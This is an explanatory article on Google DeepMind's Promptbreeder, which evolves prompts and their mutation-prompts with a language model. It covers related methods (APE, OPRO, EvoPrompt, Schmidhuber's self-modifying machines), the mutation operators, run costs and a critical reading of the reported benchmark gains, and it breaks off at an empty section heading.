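# Promptbreeder: DeepMind's system for evolving prompts and the instructions that rewrite them

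## Prompts as programs: the ideas behind Promptbreeder

Promptbreeder is a method that uses a large language model to improve prompts, the written instructions that people give such models. Chrisantha Fernando, Dylan Banarse, Henryk Michalewski, Simon Osindero and Tim Rocktäschel of Google DeepMind published it in September 2023. The system maintains a collection of prompts, has the model rewrite them, and keeps those that lead to the most correct answers on training questions. The model also rewrites the instructions that tell it how to rewrite prompts, which is why the authors call the system self-referential.

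Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023) first described the method in the preprint *Promptbreeder*. A revised version with additional comparison experiments (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2024) appeared under the same title at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna. The reasoning behind the method is the same in both. It combines attempts to automate prompt writing with a much older effort to build machines that improve how they learn. These two lines of research previously had little to do with each other.

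### Prompting

A language model estimates which text is likely to follow a given text, and it answers a question by continuing the text it receives. A prompt is text placed around the question to steer that continuation. Changing the prompt does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers it acquired in training.

In zero-shot prompting, the model receives only a description of the task. In few-shot prompting, it also receives worked examples, typically 10 to 100 in the tests in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, uses translation as an example. The zero-shot prompt is an instruction to translate English to French followed by the word "cheese", and the few-shot prompt adds several translated words between the two. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021), Reynolds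 and McDonell argued that examples often just help GPT-3 locate a task it has already learned, and showed that a well-phrased prompt without examples could do better. If they were right, much of a model's ability may go unused because its prompts are poorly worded.

Chain-of-thought prompting gave some support to that suspicion. An ordinary few-shot example pairs a question (Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three; how many does he have?) with its answer, 11. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the steps in between. Models given eight such examples wrote out their own steps for new questions, and the largest models more than doubled their accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Accuracy fell back to roughly the level of ordinary few-shot prompting when the models produced a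 row of dots instead of the reasoning, or gave the reasoning after the answer. The gains appeared only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. Fernando and colleagues found this encouraging, because if stronger models benefit more from better prompting, a system that improves prompts might become more effective as models improve.

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model can be prompted to reason without examples. Putting the sentence "Let's think step by step" before the answer raised an OpenAI model's accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%, though eight examples with reasoning still did better, at 48.7%. The procedure calls the model twice, first to produce the reasoning and then to extract a final answer from it.

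Yet nobody can tell from a phrase's meaning how well it will work as a prompt. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured this on PaLM 2-L, the Google model also used in Promptbreeder's main experiments. "Let's think step by step." scored 71.8% on GSM8K and "Let's solve the problem together." scored 60.5%, but a combination of the two, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step.", scored only 49.4%. When near-paraphrases differ this much, a person writing prompts by hand is mostly guessing, and there is a case for a systematic search.

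### Evolutionary algorithms

An evolutionary algorithm is one way to do such a search. It starts with a set of candidate solutions (the population) and scores how well each one performs (its fitness). Fitter candidates are more likely to be chosen as parents (selection). The algorithm then makes altered copies of the parents (mutation) or combines parts of two of them (crossover), scores the new candidates, discards weak ones and repeats. It works without information about which changes will bring improvement, so it suits problems where one can measure success but has no formula for it.

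*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied roulette-wheel selection to prompts. A candidate with score s_i becomes a parent with probability s_i / Σ s_j, so three prompts that score 80, 60 and 60 have chances of 40%, 30% and 30%. Promptbreeder uses a binary tournament instead. It draws two members of the population, compares them, and overwrites the loser with an altered copy of the winner. With either method, weaker candidates need some chance of surviving for a while, because a search that only alters its current best candidate tends to get stuck at a point where no small change helps.

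Prompts used to be hard to evolve because classical mutation operators change each element of a sequence independently, and randomly swapping a few words in a sentence usually makes it ungrammatical or meaningless. A language model avoids this problem because it can rephrase an instruction and return readable text. Fernando and colleagues compare Promptbreeder to Picbreeder, a 2008 program in which people guide the evolution of increasingly interesting pictures, but Promptbreeder explores prompts without human guidance.

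### Models that write prompts: APE, OPRO and EvoPrompt

Reynolds and McDonell had already proposed "metaprompts", which lead a model to write its own prompt for a task. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, turned the idea into a measured search called Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). They looked for the instruction ρ with the highest expected score:

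ρ* = arg max_ρ E[ f(ρ, Q, A) ]

Here Q is a question and A is its correct answer. In the simplest case, f is 1 if the model produces A when given ρ followed by Q, and 0 otherwise.

APE starts with a few input-output pairs, five in the main experiments. A model proposes instructions that could have produced those outputs from those inputs, 50 of them by default. APE scores the proposals on a small part of the training data, drops the poor ones, tests the promising ones on more examples, and returns the best. Zhou and colleagues also tried repeating the cycle with model-written variants of the high scorers, but left this out of the default method. The pool as a whole improved from round to round, but the best instruction tended to stay the same, and quality seemed to stabilize after three rounds. In a comparison on six tasks, iteration helped slightly where APE had been doing worse than human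 prompt writers and made little difference elsewhere.

Promptbreeder starts from this result. Fernando and colleagues blame the plateau partly on a loss of diversity, and APE's single rewriting instruction does ask for prompts similar to the current best, which would narrow the pool. Their remedy is to vary the rewriting instructions, use several kinds of mutation, and actively keep the population diverse. Zhou and colleagues instead expected iteration to help mainly where a good first batch is hard to produce, which suggests that on other tasks the first batch already contains most of the good prompts. Promptbreeder's own first batch is unusually varied, so its gains could come from that batch rather than from evolution. The 2024 version therefore includes a comparison with about 2,000 starting prompts that never went through evolution.

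Two other systems came out in the same month as Promptbreeder. One was Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO), by Yang and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind. OPRO uses a long text called the meta-prompt, which contains the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, from lowest to highest, three sample problems, and a request for a new instruction with the highest possible score. At each step, the model responds to the meta-prompt eight times. OPRO then scores the eight new instructions and updates the list.

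This arrangement gave some evidence that iteration can help after all. When Yang and colleagues had a model write 50 instructions for GSM8K in a single step, none beat the plain phrase they started from. When the model instead wrote eight instructions at a time over five steps, one scored about 15 points higher than that phrase on the test set.

During an OPRO run, the list of examples and scores changes, but the request, which the researchers wrote, stays fixed. In Promptbreeder, each member of the population has its own mutation-prompt, an instruction for rewriting its task-prompts (the texts that accompany the questions), and the model rewrites the mutation-prompts too. To score prompts on GSM8K, OPRO selects 3.5% of the training problems, about 260, and uses the same ones for the whole run, while Promptbreeder draws a new random batch of 100 from the full training set for every evaluation.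 This makes individual scores noisier, but Fernando and colleagues believed that a small fixed set would risk producing prompts that do less well on new questions.

Yang and colleagues got better results when the meta-prompt showed the scores. Fernando and colleagues, however, found in preliminary trials that their model could not interpret such scores and copied existing prompts instead, so they left the scores out.

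EvoPrompt, by Guo and colleagues at Tsinghua University, Microsoft Research and Northeastern University, is closer to Promptbreeder because it also evolves a population of prompts. One version uses a genetic algorithm. The model crosses two parent prompts and mutates the result, and the best N prompts, old and new, form the next population. Another version imitates differential evolution, which builds a new numerical vector from three existing ones as y = a + F(b − c), where F is a scaling factor. Sentences can't be subtracted, so EvoPrompt has the model find the parts where two prompts differ, change only those parts, and work them into the best prompt found so far. The model then crosses the result with an existing prompt.

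Guo and colleagues designed these steps in advance, and the model follows the same ones in every generation, so EvoPrompt has no counterpart to Promptbreeder's evolving mutation-prompts. EvoPrompt also requires more from the user at the start. Fernando and colleagues describe its first population as hand-designed for the task, a slight overstatement, since Guo and colleagues mixed existing manual prompts with some that a model had written. Promptbreeder needs a one-sentence description of the task and two general lists, one of hints and one of rewriting instructions, that it uses for every task.

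The starting phrases can matter a lot. When Yang and colleagues gave EvoPrompt two generic ones on GSM8K, both versions of EvoPrompt lowered accuracy, which they attributed to the lack of sample problems in its instructions. They were testing a rival to their own method, but they also reported that the differential-evolution version found better prompts on another task when it started from more specific phrases.

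### Schmidhuber's self-modifying machines

The ambition to evolve the rewriting instructions as well comes from elsewhere. In an ordinary neural network the weights change during training, but the rule that changes them is the programmer's and stays put. Jürgen Schmidhuber, then at the Technical University of Munich, asked whether a network could run and improve that rule itself. His answer, in *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (1993), was a design in which every connection has an address. Some of the network's output units select an address, and a special input then supplies the current value of that weight, so that the network can read itself. Other outputs select a weight to change, and one more, Δ, sets the amount:

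w_ij(t+1) = w_ij(t) + Δ(t) · g(‖adr(w_ij) − mod(t)‖²)

In this formula, w_ij is the weight of the connection from unit j to unit i, adr(w_ij) is its address, and mod(t) is the address the network selects at time t. The function g is close to 1 when the two addresses match and close to 0 otherwise, so only the selected weight changes. The network also receives its errors as inputs. The connections that control Δ and mod have addresses like all the others, so the network can change how it changes itself, and how it changes that, limited in principle only by time and storage.

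Schmidhuber presented the design as a thought experiment to show that such a thing is possible. Conventional gradient descent still has to find the initial weights from which the self-modification starts, and he warned that this search would run into an unusually large number of local minima. The storage his algorithm needs also grows with the square of the number of connections, so a million connections would require about a trillion stored values. Nearly thirty years later, Irie, Schlag and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, noted in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (2022) that few practical studies had followed the proposals of the 1990s.

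*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a second design, the Gödel machine, which sets a much stricter condition on change. The machine starts with a program in two parts. One part acts in the world and collects rewards, and the other searches for a proof that making a particular rewrite to the program now gives higher expected future reward than leaving the program alone. The machine makes the rewrite only if it finds such a proof. The rewrite may replace any part of the program, including the proof search.

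Leaving the program alone includes the option of searching on for something better, so a rewrite that passes the test is the best one available relative to the machine's axioms and resources. But the machine cannot adopt an improvement whose value it cannot prove, either because its axioms are too weak (Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable) or because it runs out of time or memory. Fernando and colleagues kept the aim of self-improvement but dropped the requirement for proof, and Promptbreeder instead selects prompts by their accuracy on training questions.

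### From weights to text

These ideas were difficult to apply to language models because the models are so large. A network that rewrites its own weights needs extra parameters to control all the existing ones, and Fernando and colleagues saw no clear way to scale this to modern language models. Many users also cannot access the weights, because the companies that own the models offer only an interface that accepts and returns text.

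Their solution treats the prompt as the program. Schmidhuber had called a neural network's weight matrix its program, but Zhou and colleagues, in their work on APE, described a language model as a computer that executes programs written in ordinary language. On this view, the weights are part of the computer, and switching from a bare question to chain-of-thought prompting changes the program without changing any weights. Because the model can write text, it can rewrite its own prompts. The instruction that governs the rewriting is also text, so the model can rewrite that too. This achieves, with almost no extra machinery, the self-reference that Schmidhuber built from addresses and special units.

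The analogy between prompts and programs is loose, because a programming language defines what each line does and nothing comparable exists for prompts. Zhou and colleagues pointed out that one can judge an instruction only by running it. Promptbreeder therefore has to test each new prompt on real questions, which makes evolution a natural fit. Working in text also has a limitation, because the model that reads and writes the prompts stays the same throughout.

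Later work treats prompts as programs more literally. In *Imprompt*, Wu, Yang and Murali (2026) built a language for writing prompts, with compilers and type checking. Dingler (2026) argues in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* that software teams should version, test and maintain their prompts like any other code.

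## How Promptbreeder evolves prompts

A Promptbreeder run on GSM8K starts from a one-sentence problem description: "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral." It also needs training questions with known answers and the two general lists of phrases that Fernando and colleagues wrote by hand.

### The first prompts

One list contains 39 thinking styles, which are general hints on approaching a problem, such as "Let's think step by step" and "What are the key assumptions underlying this problem?" Others suggest working with other people. The other list contains 56 mutation-prompts. Some ask for more detailed advice, and one asks for a change "in a way that no self-respecting LLM would". A few entries fit their purpose badly. The last six mutation-prompts are about correcting a piece of work, and four thinking styles mention a "current best solution" that the start-up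 text does not include.

To make a task-prompt, Promptbreeder draws a random phrase from each list and joins both to the problem description. In the 2024 version's example, the text opens with "Let's think step by step" and continues with the mutation-prompt "Make a variant of the prompt", although this is not among the 56. It then gives the problem description, labelled INSTRUCTION, and ends with the label INSTRUCTION MUTANT. Because the text ends with a label for a changed instruction, the model tends to continue it with one, and this continuation becomes the task-prompt. The 2023 version puts the mutation-prompt before the thinking style but otherwise works the same way.

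The results vary widely. Early task-prompts for GSM8K included "Draw a diagram representing the problem" and "Do NOT use words to write your answer". Another was an instruction to explain why systemic or structural issues would not be the cause, which seems to come from a thinking style about social problems. The two lists allow 56 × 39 = 2,184 pairings, and a population of 50 uses at most 100 of them.

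Promptbreeder runs this procedure twice for each unit of evolution, since a unit normally has two task-prompts. The unit also keeps a mutation-prompt for later rewriting. The paper describes drawing a mutation-prompt for each task-prompt but storing only one per unit, and does not explain which one is kept.

Fernando and colleagues advise users to add their own knowledge of a subject to the lists. The 2024 version also describes a way to generate the lists automatically. The model receives the problem description and a request for ten diverse ideas that help with such tasks. Each idea then replaces the description in the same request, and the process continues for three levels. For GSM8K, the first level included drawing a diagram and writing the problem as equations, and lower levels broke the second of these into steps such as identifying the unknown variables.

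### From a question to a score

Promptbreeder uses the two task-prompts one after the other. Fernando and colleagues took this arrangement from Plan-and-Solve, a prompting method that has the model make a plan before carrying it out. In the first step, the model receives the first task-prompt and the question, and writes out its working. In the second, it receives that working, the second task-prompt and a fixed phrase, "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which it completes with a number.

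One evolved GSM8K unit shows the sequence. In the problem, Josh makes 12 bracelets for $1 each, sells them for $1.50 each, buys a box of cookies and has $3 left, and the model has to find the price of the cookies. The first task-prompt was an instruction to solve the problem without a calculator. The model wrote that Josh earned $18 and spent $12 on supplies, which left $6, so the cookies cost $3. The second task-prompt was just "1, 2, 3, 4", and after the closing phrase the model gave the answer 3, which it had already worked out in the first step.

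Promptbreeder repeats this for 100 questions, drawn at random from the training set, and calculates the unit's fitness:

F(u) = (1/100) · Σ [aᵢ(u) = Aᵢ]

Here u is the unit, aᵢ(u) is the answer the model gives to question i with that unit's prompts, and Aᵢ is the correct answer. The bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Only the final answer is scored, so a unit gets full credit for a correct number even if the reasoning behind it is bad.

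The model answers at temperature 0, always picking the most probable next piece of text, so the randomness in a unit's score comes mainly from the choice of questions. A batch of 100 questions is a small sample. A unit with a true accuracy p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/100), which is 4 percentage points when p is 80%. If one unit would get 80% of all training questions right and another 75%, and each answers its own batch of 100, the better one scores higher only about four times in five.

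### Fifty units in pairs

Promptbreeder then pairs the 50 units at random and holds a binary tournament in each pair, a scheme from Inman Harvey's "microbial" genetic algorithm. The winner stays, and a mutated copy of it overwrites the loser. Each generation consists of 25 contests and therefore 50 fitness evaluations, so 20 generations produce 500 new units.

A weak unit survives whenever it is paired with a weaker one, and even a strong one can be eliminated if it happens to score badly on a single batch of questions. Fernando and colleagues ran most experiments for 1,000 to 2,000 evaluations, until training fitness seemed to level off. They then took the fittest unit from the whole run, even if it had been eliminated, and measured its accuracy on separate test questions.

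The separate test is necessary because the highest of so many noisy scores is partly due to luck. If every unit in a run had a true accuracy of 80%, the highest of 1,000 scores would still be about 92%. Testing on new questions removes that inflation from the reported result, but the unit with the highest training score may not be the best one the run produced.

Promptbreeder mutates the copy of the winner with an operator it picks at random, with equal probabilities. Fernando and colleagues say there are nine operators but name ten. Two of the ten, crossover and context shuffling, are applied in addition to another operator, which would leave eight to choose from. The researchers do not explain why these numbers differ.

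### Rewriting a task-prompt

The standard operator, first-order prompt generation, uses the unit's own mutation-prompt:

P′ = LLM(M + P)

P is the existing task-prompt, M is the mutation-prompt, and P′ is the new task-prompt. The plus sign joins the two texts, and LLM( ) is the language model's continuation. If M is "Say that instruction again in another way", with a ban on reusing the original words, the model should return a paraphrase of P. The input has the same labels as at the start of the run but no thinking style.

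Zero-order prompt generation creates a new task-prompt from the problem description, without using the existing task-prompts. Promptbreeder gives the model the description followed by "A list of 100 hints:" and takes the first hint as the new task-prompt. Task-prompts can drift away from the task after many rewrites, and this operator keeps supplying new ones close to the original description.

Three other operators show the model a list of prompts and have it continue the list. Fernando and colleagues based the simplest on estimation-of-distribution algorithms, which use patterns across a whole population instead of altering one parent. The model sees the population's task-prompts as a numbered list in random order, without their scores. To remove near-duplicates beforehand, Promptbreeder turns each prompt into a vector with BERT, an older Google language model, and leaves out any prompt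 whose vector has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with that of another prompt in the list. The cosine similarity of vectors a and b is (a · b)/(|a||b|), which equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

A second version, EDA Rank and Index Mutation, sorts the same list from worst to best but falsely labels it "A List of Responses in descending order of score". If the list has 12 prompts, the heading also describes number 13 as the best response and as more similar to number 12 than to number 1. This contradicts the label, since the last entry in a descending list would be the worst.

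The 2024 version describes the experiments that led to this. Fernando and colleagues wrote some prompts by hand, assigned them invented scores, and had their PaLM model write new prompts from the list. They measured how similar the new prompts were to the best one, and checked whether reversing the ranking changed the similarity. It made no difference when the list gave numerical scores. When they showed the model two sentences and asked for more like sentence 1 and unlike sentence 2, swapping the numbers changed the output. A correctly described ascending list also had an effect, but the new prompts were too similar to the entries at the bottom. Combining the ascending order with the contradictory description gave more varied prompts that still depended on the ranking.

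This looks like a fix for one model's habits, and Fernando and colleagues recommend repeating the tests before using the operator with another model. As a side effect, the heading itself turned up as a task-prompt in a run on a task that asks for the first letter of a word.

For lineage-based mutation, Promptbreeder keeps a record of each unit's ancestors that were the best in the population at the time. It lists them in chronological order, without removing similar prompts, under the heading "GENOTYPES FOUND IN ASCENDING ORDER OF QUALITY", and the model writes the next entry. Fernando and colleagues hoped that a series of improving prompts would give the model a clearer direction than the current population would, provided the model could use the trend.

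### Rewriting the mutation-prompt

The operators above change what the model reads when it answers questions. Hyper-mutation changes the instruction for rewriting. In its first-order form, the formula is:

M′ = LLM(H + M)

M is the unit's current mutation-prompt, M′ is the new one, and H is the hyper-mutation-prompt, "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:". Fernando and colleagues wrote H, and it stays the same throughout the run.

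A mutation-prompt never answers a question, so it has no fitness of its own. Promptbreeder therefore applies the new one to the unit's task-prompt immediately:

P″ = LLM(M′ + P) = LLM(LLM(H + M) + P)

P″ is the task-prompt that results from both steps. If it scores well, the unit is likely to survive, including M′. This tests M′ only indirectly, so a good mutation-prompt can disappear because it produced one poor task-prompt, and a useless one can survive alongside a task-prompt that was already good.

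Zero-order hyper-mutation generates a new mutation-prompt without using the old one. Promptbreeder joins the problem description to a random thinking style, takes the model's continuation as the new mutation-prompt, and again applies it immediately. Fernando and colleagues call this identical to the start-up procedure, although they also say the first mutation-prompts come from the handwritten list. As they describe it, the input doesn't include a request for an instruction about rewriting, so the model could instead continue with a hint about word problems, and Promptbreeder would still use that hint as a mutation-prompt.

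Promptbreeder draws from eight or nine operators, including these two, so a run with 500 new units would create roughly 110 to 125 new mutation-prompts.

### Learning from answers and from other units

The remaining operators reuse material the run has already produced. One, the Lamarckian operator, is named after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, the naturalist who thought that organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives. The prompts are the genotype, the working out they lead to is the phenotype, and the operator uses the phenotype to produce a new genotype. It gives the model the sentence "I gave a friend an instruction and some advice", then working out that led to correct answers, and finally "The instruction was:". The model then fills in an instruction that could have produced this working out, much as APE infers an instruction from inputs and outputs.

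In the paper's example, the model receives two solved algebra questions and writes an instruction to break the question down, with tips to read carefully, understand the terms, choose wisely and double-check. Those tips were already in the solutions because an earlier task-prompt had contained them, so the operator mostly recovered existing advice. One of the solutions reaches its answer through two lines of algebra that don't follow, but Promptbreeder accepts it because it checks only the final answer. Fernando and colleagues consider the operator critical when the problem description is missing, too thin or misleading, because successful solutions then contain better information about the task.

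After 10% of mutations, Promptbreeder also applies crossover, which replaces one of the new unit's task-prompts with a task-prompt from another unit chosen by roulette-wheel selection. It never applies crossover to mutation-prompts.

Context shuffling applies only to few-shot runs, in which each unit also carries two or three worked answers. These come before the task-prompt and show the model what form its working should take. Promptbreeder takes them from the model's earlier attempts and keeps only those that ended in a correct answer. When the list is full, a new correct solution replaces an old one after each evaluation. Promptbreeder also occasionally resamples the whole list. The paper gives the chance of this as 10% and also as the inverse of the maximum list length, but does not make clear how the two combine.

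### Keeping the population varied

A model that keeps rewriting its own output can drift off the subject or get stuck in a pattern. Fernando and colleagues saw both when they fed output back into the model with no other context. The many operators and the 0.95 similarity filter counteract this, but the filter only affects which prompts are shown to the model in the population lists and does not remove duplicates from the population.

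For runs that got stuck at a local optimum, where no small change helps, Fernando and colleagues had additional measures. One is fitness sharing, which lowers a unit's score when the population contains many similar prompts. The usual formula is:

fᵢ′ = fᵢ / Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

Here fᵢ is the original fitness of unit i, fᵢ′ is the adjusted fitness, and sᵢⱼ measures the similarity between units i and j, from 0 for unrelated prompts to 1 for identical ones. The sum includes unit i itself. Five identical prompts would each keep a fifth of their fitness, so an unusual prompt with a moderate score could beat them. Promptbreeder measures similarity with BERT here too, but Fernando and colleagues do not give their exact formula.

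Promptbreeder also puts a string of random characters, typically 50, in front of the model's input. The string has no meaning, but changing the input can lead the model to produce a different continuation.

The last measure is to let the temperature evolve. When the model rewrites prompts, it chooses each next token (a word or part of a word) with a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the model's score for that token and T is the temperature. A higher T makes unlikely tokens more common. Each unit starts with a T between 1.0 and 2.0, and each time it is copied, the copy's T shifts by a random amount between −0.2 and 0.2. These high temperatures make unusual rewritings more likely but risk producing nonsense. Selection can then favour temperatures that produce better prompts.

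### The cost of a run

Promptbreeder uses nearly all its model calls to test prompts. The 2024 version of the paper describes a typical experiment with 50 units, batches of 100 questions and 20 generations. This requires 50 × 20 = 1,000 fitness evaluations, or 100,000 attempts at a question. Each attempt takes two calls, one for the working out and one for the answer, so testing needs about 200,000 calls. Writing the 500 new units adds at most about 1,000 calls. Guo and colleagues found the same imbalance in EvoPrompt, which makes N × T × (1 + |D|) requests for N prompts, T iterations and |D| test questions.

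Such a run read about 301 million tokens, wrote 6 million, and took an estimated 12 hours. Fernando and colleagues typically ran 8 to 16 copies of the model in parallel. Each attempt used about 3,000 tokens of reading and 60 of writing, because the model rereads the prompts and any worked answers for every question, while its solutions are short.

The output figure does not quite match the limits Fernando and colleagues give elsewhere in the paper: 50 tokens for a rewritten prompt, 30 for the working out and 5 for the final answer. At 35 tokens per attempt, 100,000 attempts could produce at most 3.5 million tokens. Some of the printed GSM8K solutions are also longer than 30 tokens, so the limits were probably looser in some runs.

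Fernando and colleagues did not give a cost for the PaLM runs. Their experiments with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which covered 8,000 evaluations with one version of the model and 2,500 with another, had a budget of $300, or about $200 at the prices when they wrote the 2024 version of the paper. *CAPO* (2025), which introduces a method designed to reduce such costs, estimates that a prompt-optimization run costs roughly $34 with GPT-4.1 and $300 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. At the token prices used in that estimate, reading 301 million tokens and writing 6 million would cost about $650 with GPT-4.1 and almost $5,000 with Claude Opus 4.

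Promptbreeder was also slow in a later comparison in *DelvePO* (2025), which presents a competing method. In tests with a small open model, that method was at least as fast as the other systems, and its speed advantage over Promptbreeder was particularly clear.

Fernando and colleagues consider the expense moderate because the user runs Promptbreeder once and can then use the resulting prompt for any number of questions. Promptbreeder also needs less memory than methods that train the model, since it stores only prompts and scores and never calculates gradients.

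## How large the gains were, and what produced them

Fernando and colleagues tested Promptbreeder mainly on eight sets of reasoning questions. The 2024 version of the paper compares several ways of prompting one model, PaLM 2-L, without worked examples. The figures below are the percentages of test questions the model answered correctly.

| Benchmark | What it asks | Chain-of-thought | Plan-and-Solve+ | Description alone | Initialization only | Promptbreeder |
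|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | Word problems with one or more steps | 99.3 | 92.5 | 84.0 | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| SingleEq | Word problems that reduce to one equation | 92.0 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 96.1 | 96.4 |
| AddSub | Addition and subtraction problems | 74.2 | 74.4 | 87.8 | 85.8 | 87.8 |
| SVAMP | Short elementary word problems | 86.7 | 86.3 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 90.2 |
| StrategyQA | Yes/no questions that take several steps | 37.3 | 50.1 | 15.9 | 70.1 | 71.8 |
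| CommonsenseQA | Multiple-choice commonsense questions | 71.9 | 73.3 | 85.3 | 81.9 | 85.4 |
| AQuA-RAT | Multiple-choice algebra problems | 37.4 | 39.4 | 59.4 | 57.9 | 62.2 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 66.5 | 60.5 | 60.1 | 65.5 | 83.9 |

The chain-of-thought prompt is "Let's think step by step." Plan-and-Solve+ is a longer fixed instruction to pick out the relevant numbers, make a plan and calculate carefully. "Description alone" means the problem description serves as both task-prompts. The paper's main text suggests that prompts also evolved from this starting point, but the table's caption doesn't mention evolution, and a score of 15.9% on StrategyQA would be hard to explain if they had evolved. The initialization-only baseline uses about 2,000 starting prompts, roughly as many as a long run would test.

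### The 2023 comparison

In the 2023 version, the chain-of-thought scores and all the few-shot baselines came from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, while Promptbreeder ran on PaLM 2-L. On SVAMP, Promptbreeder scored 90.2% and chain-of-thought scored 69.9%, a gap of 20.3 points. When Fernando and colleagues later ran the chain-of-thought prompt on PaLM 2-L, it scored 86.7%. So 16.8 points of the gap came from changing the model, and only 3.5 from changing the prompt.

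Comparing results from different models could also understate a gain. On StrategyQA, chain-of-thought prompting scored 63.8% with text-davinci-003 but 37.3% with PaLM 2-L, so the 2023 comparison understated Promptbreeder's advantage on the same model. Fernando and colleagues had already run Plan-and-Solve and APE's prompt on PaLM 2-L in 2023, which made those comparisons fairer, but they had no baseline that showed whether the gains required evolution.

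### What evolution added

Evolution added 18.4 points over the initialization-only baseline on GSM8K, but only 0.3 to 4.3 points on the other seven benchmarks. Fernando and colleagues point out that Promptbreeder beat the baseline on all eight, but several of these differences are tiny.

On MultiArith, accuracy rose from 99.4% to 99.7%. Fernando and colleagues describe this as a 50% reduction in errors, equivalent to a gain of 17.25 points on GSM8K. But MultiArith has only 600 problems, and they used half for training. Each of the 300 test questions is worth a third of a point, so the gain is probably a single question. The 0.3-point gain on SingleEq is also about one question, and the 2.0-point gain on AddSub is about four. AQuA-RAT's standard test set has 254 questions, so a score near 60% has a standard error of about 3 points, and even the 4.3-point gain there could be largely due to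 chance. The table has one score per cell and no error bars.

The bare problem description does surprisingly well. It ties with Promptbreeder on AddSub and is 0.1 points behind on CommonsenseQA. On these two benchmarks and AQuA-RAT, it also beats the initialization-only baseline, so the thinking styles and mutation-prompts made the starting prompts worse than the sentence they were meant to improve. Evolution then mostly made up for that loss. The CommonsenseQA result is even more surprising because the description wrongly calls each question a "multiple choice math word problem", a phrase apparently copied from AQuA-RAT. The questions are about such things as where one would find a revolving door.

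That leaves GSM8K as the main evidence for evolution, and the baseline there looks weak. It scored 65.5%, below the 66.5% for "Let's think step by step", one of the thinking styles used to create the starting prompts. The selection method may be responsible. Fernando and colleagues don't describe how they picked a winner from the 2,000 prompts, but if they scored each on one batch of 100 questions, a lucky prompt could easily have beaten a better one. If most of the prompts had a true accuracy of 65%, the luckiest would score about 81%, more than a prompt with a true accuracy of 75% usually would. This problem affects evolution less because successful units produce descendants, which are scored on new questions.

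Other fixed prompts also did much better than the baseline on GSM8K. APE's prompt, which asks the model to work step by step to be sure of the answer, scored 77.9%. OPRO's "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" scored 80.2%, which reduces Promptbreeder's lead to 3.7 points. That comparison is uncertain because the OPRO figure was reported at its release, and differences in test conditions can change a score by more than 3.7 points. For example, "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% on GSM8K when Yang and colleagues tested it on PaLM 2-L, but 66.5% in the Promptbreeder experiments.

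Both of these sentences came from automated searches, so they support the idea of searching for prompts. They are weaker evidence that the mutation-prompts must evolve too.

### Answers in the wrong form

The description alone scored 15.9% on StrategyQA, where guessing yes or no at random would score about 50%. PaLM 2-L more likely scored this low because it often failed to give "yes" or "no" where the scoring program checked for it than because it knew the answers and gave the opposite, but Fernando and colleagues do not report an analysis of the errors. The chain-of-thought prompt, which scored 37.3%, probably had the same problem.

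If so, much of Promptbreeder's 55.9-point advantage over the description on StrategyQA comes from getting the model to answer in the right form. That helps someone who needs usable answers, but it is not an improvement in reasoning. The initialization-only baseline already reached 70.1%, so changing the wording fixed most of the problem without evolution.

### The prompts that won

The best zero-shot prompt for GSM8K was the word "SOLUTION" followed by a stray quotation mark. It beat a much more conventional prompt that Promptbreeder had also evolved, which asked for correct notation, full sentences and neat working. One of the two task-prompts for AddSub was "You know what's cool? A million dollars." The first task-prompt for SVAMP was "visualise solve number".

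"SOLUTION" may have worked because PaLM 2-L had not been trained to follow instructions, so it continued the text of a prompt. In textbooks and on homework sites, the heading "Solution" usually comes right before a worked answer, and the prompt may have led the model to write one more reliably than an instruction could. This is a guess, but it would also explain why such a prompt is hard for a person to think of.

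Other winning prompts were close to the starting material. For MultiArith, the first prompt was the problem description followed by "Let's think step by step", and for CommonsenseQA it was the mistaken description, unchanged.

In few-shot runs, where each unit also includes worked answers, the prompts often became nonsense. The best AddSub unit had "The mutant" and "mutant" as its task-prompts, the best SVAMP unit began with a pair of dates from 2013, and the best SingleEq unit began with a passage about not believing things just because one has heard them. Fernando and colleagues found that the worked answers affected fitness more than the task-prompts did. Once the examples show the model what to do, a poor prompt barely lowers fitness, so there is little selection against it.

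With few-shot prompts, Promptbreeder scored 93.7% on SVAMP and 98.9% on SingleEq. It improved on its own zero-shot score on every benchmark except GSM8K, where it fell slightly to 83.5%. Handwritten chain-of-thought examples did better on CommonsenseQA, with 87.4% against 85.9%. But on SVAMP and SingleEq, such examples scored only 47.7% and 48.0% with PaLM 2-L, far below what the same model achieved without examples. That suggests a problem with how the examples were used, so Promptbreeder's leads of 46 and 51 points probably overstate its advantage.

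The printed examples also show the model reaching a limit on output length. In one AddSub problem, its working stops at "6 + 8 +", and it completes the sum only in the final answer. Such a limit gives prompts that lead straight to the calculation an advantage over those that encourage a long explanation. This may have favoured short prompts like "SOLUTION" over the more elaborate instructions that people write.

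### Hate speech, language tasks and another model

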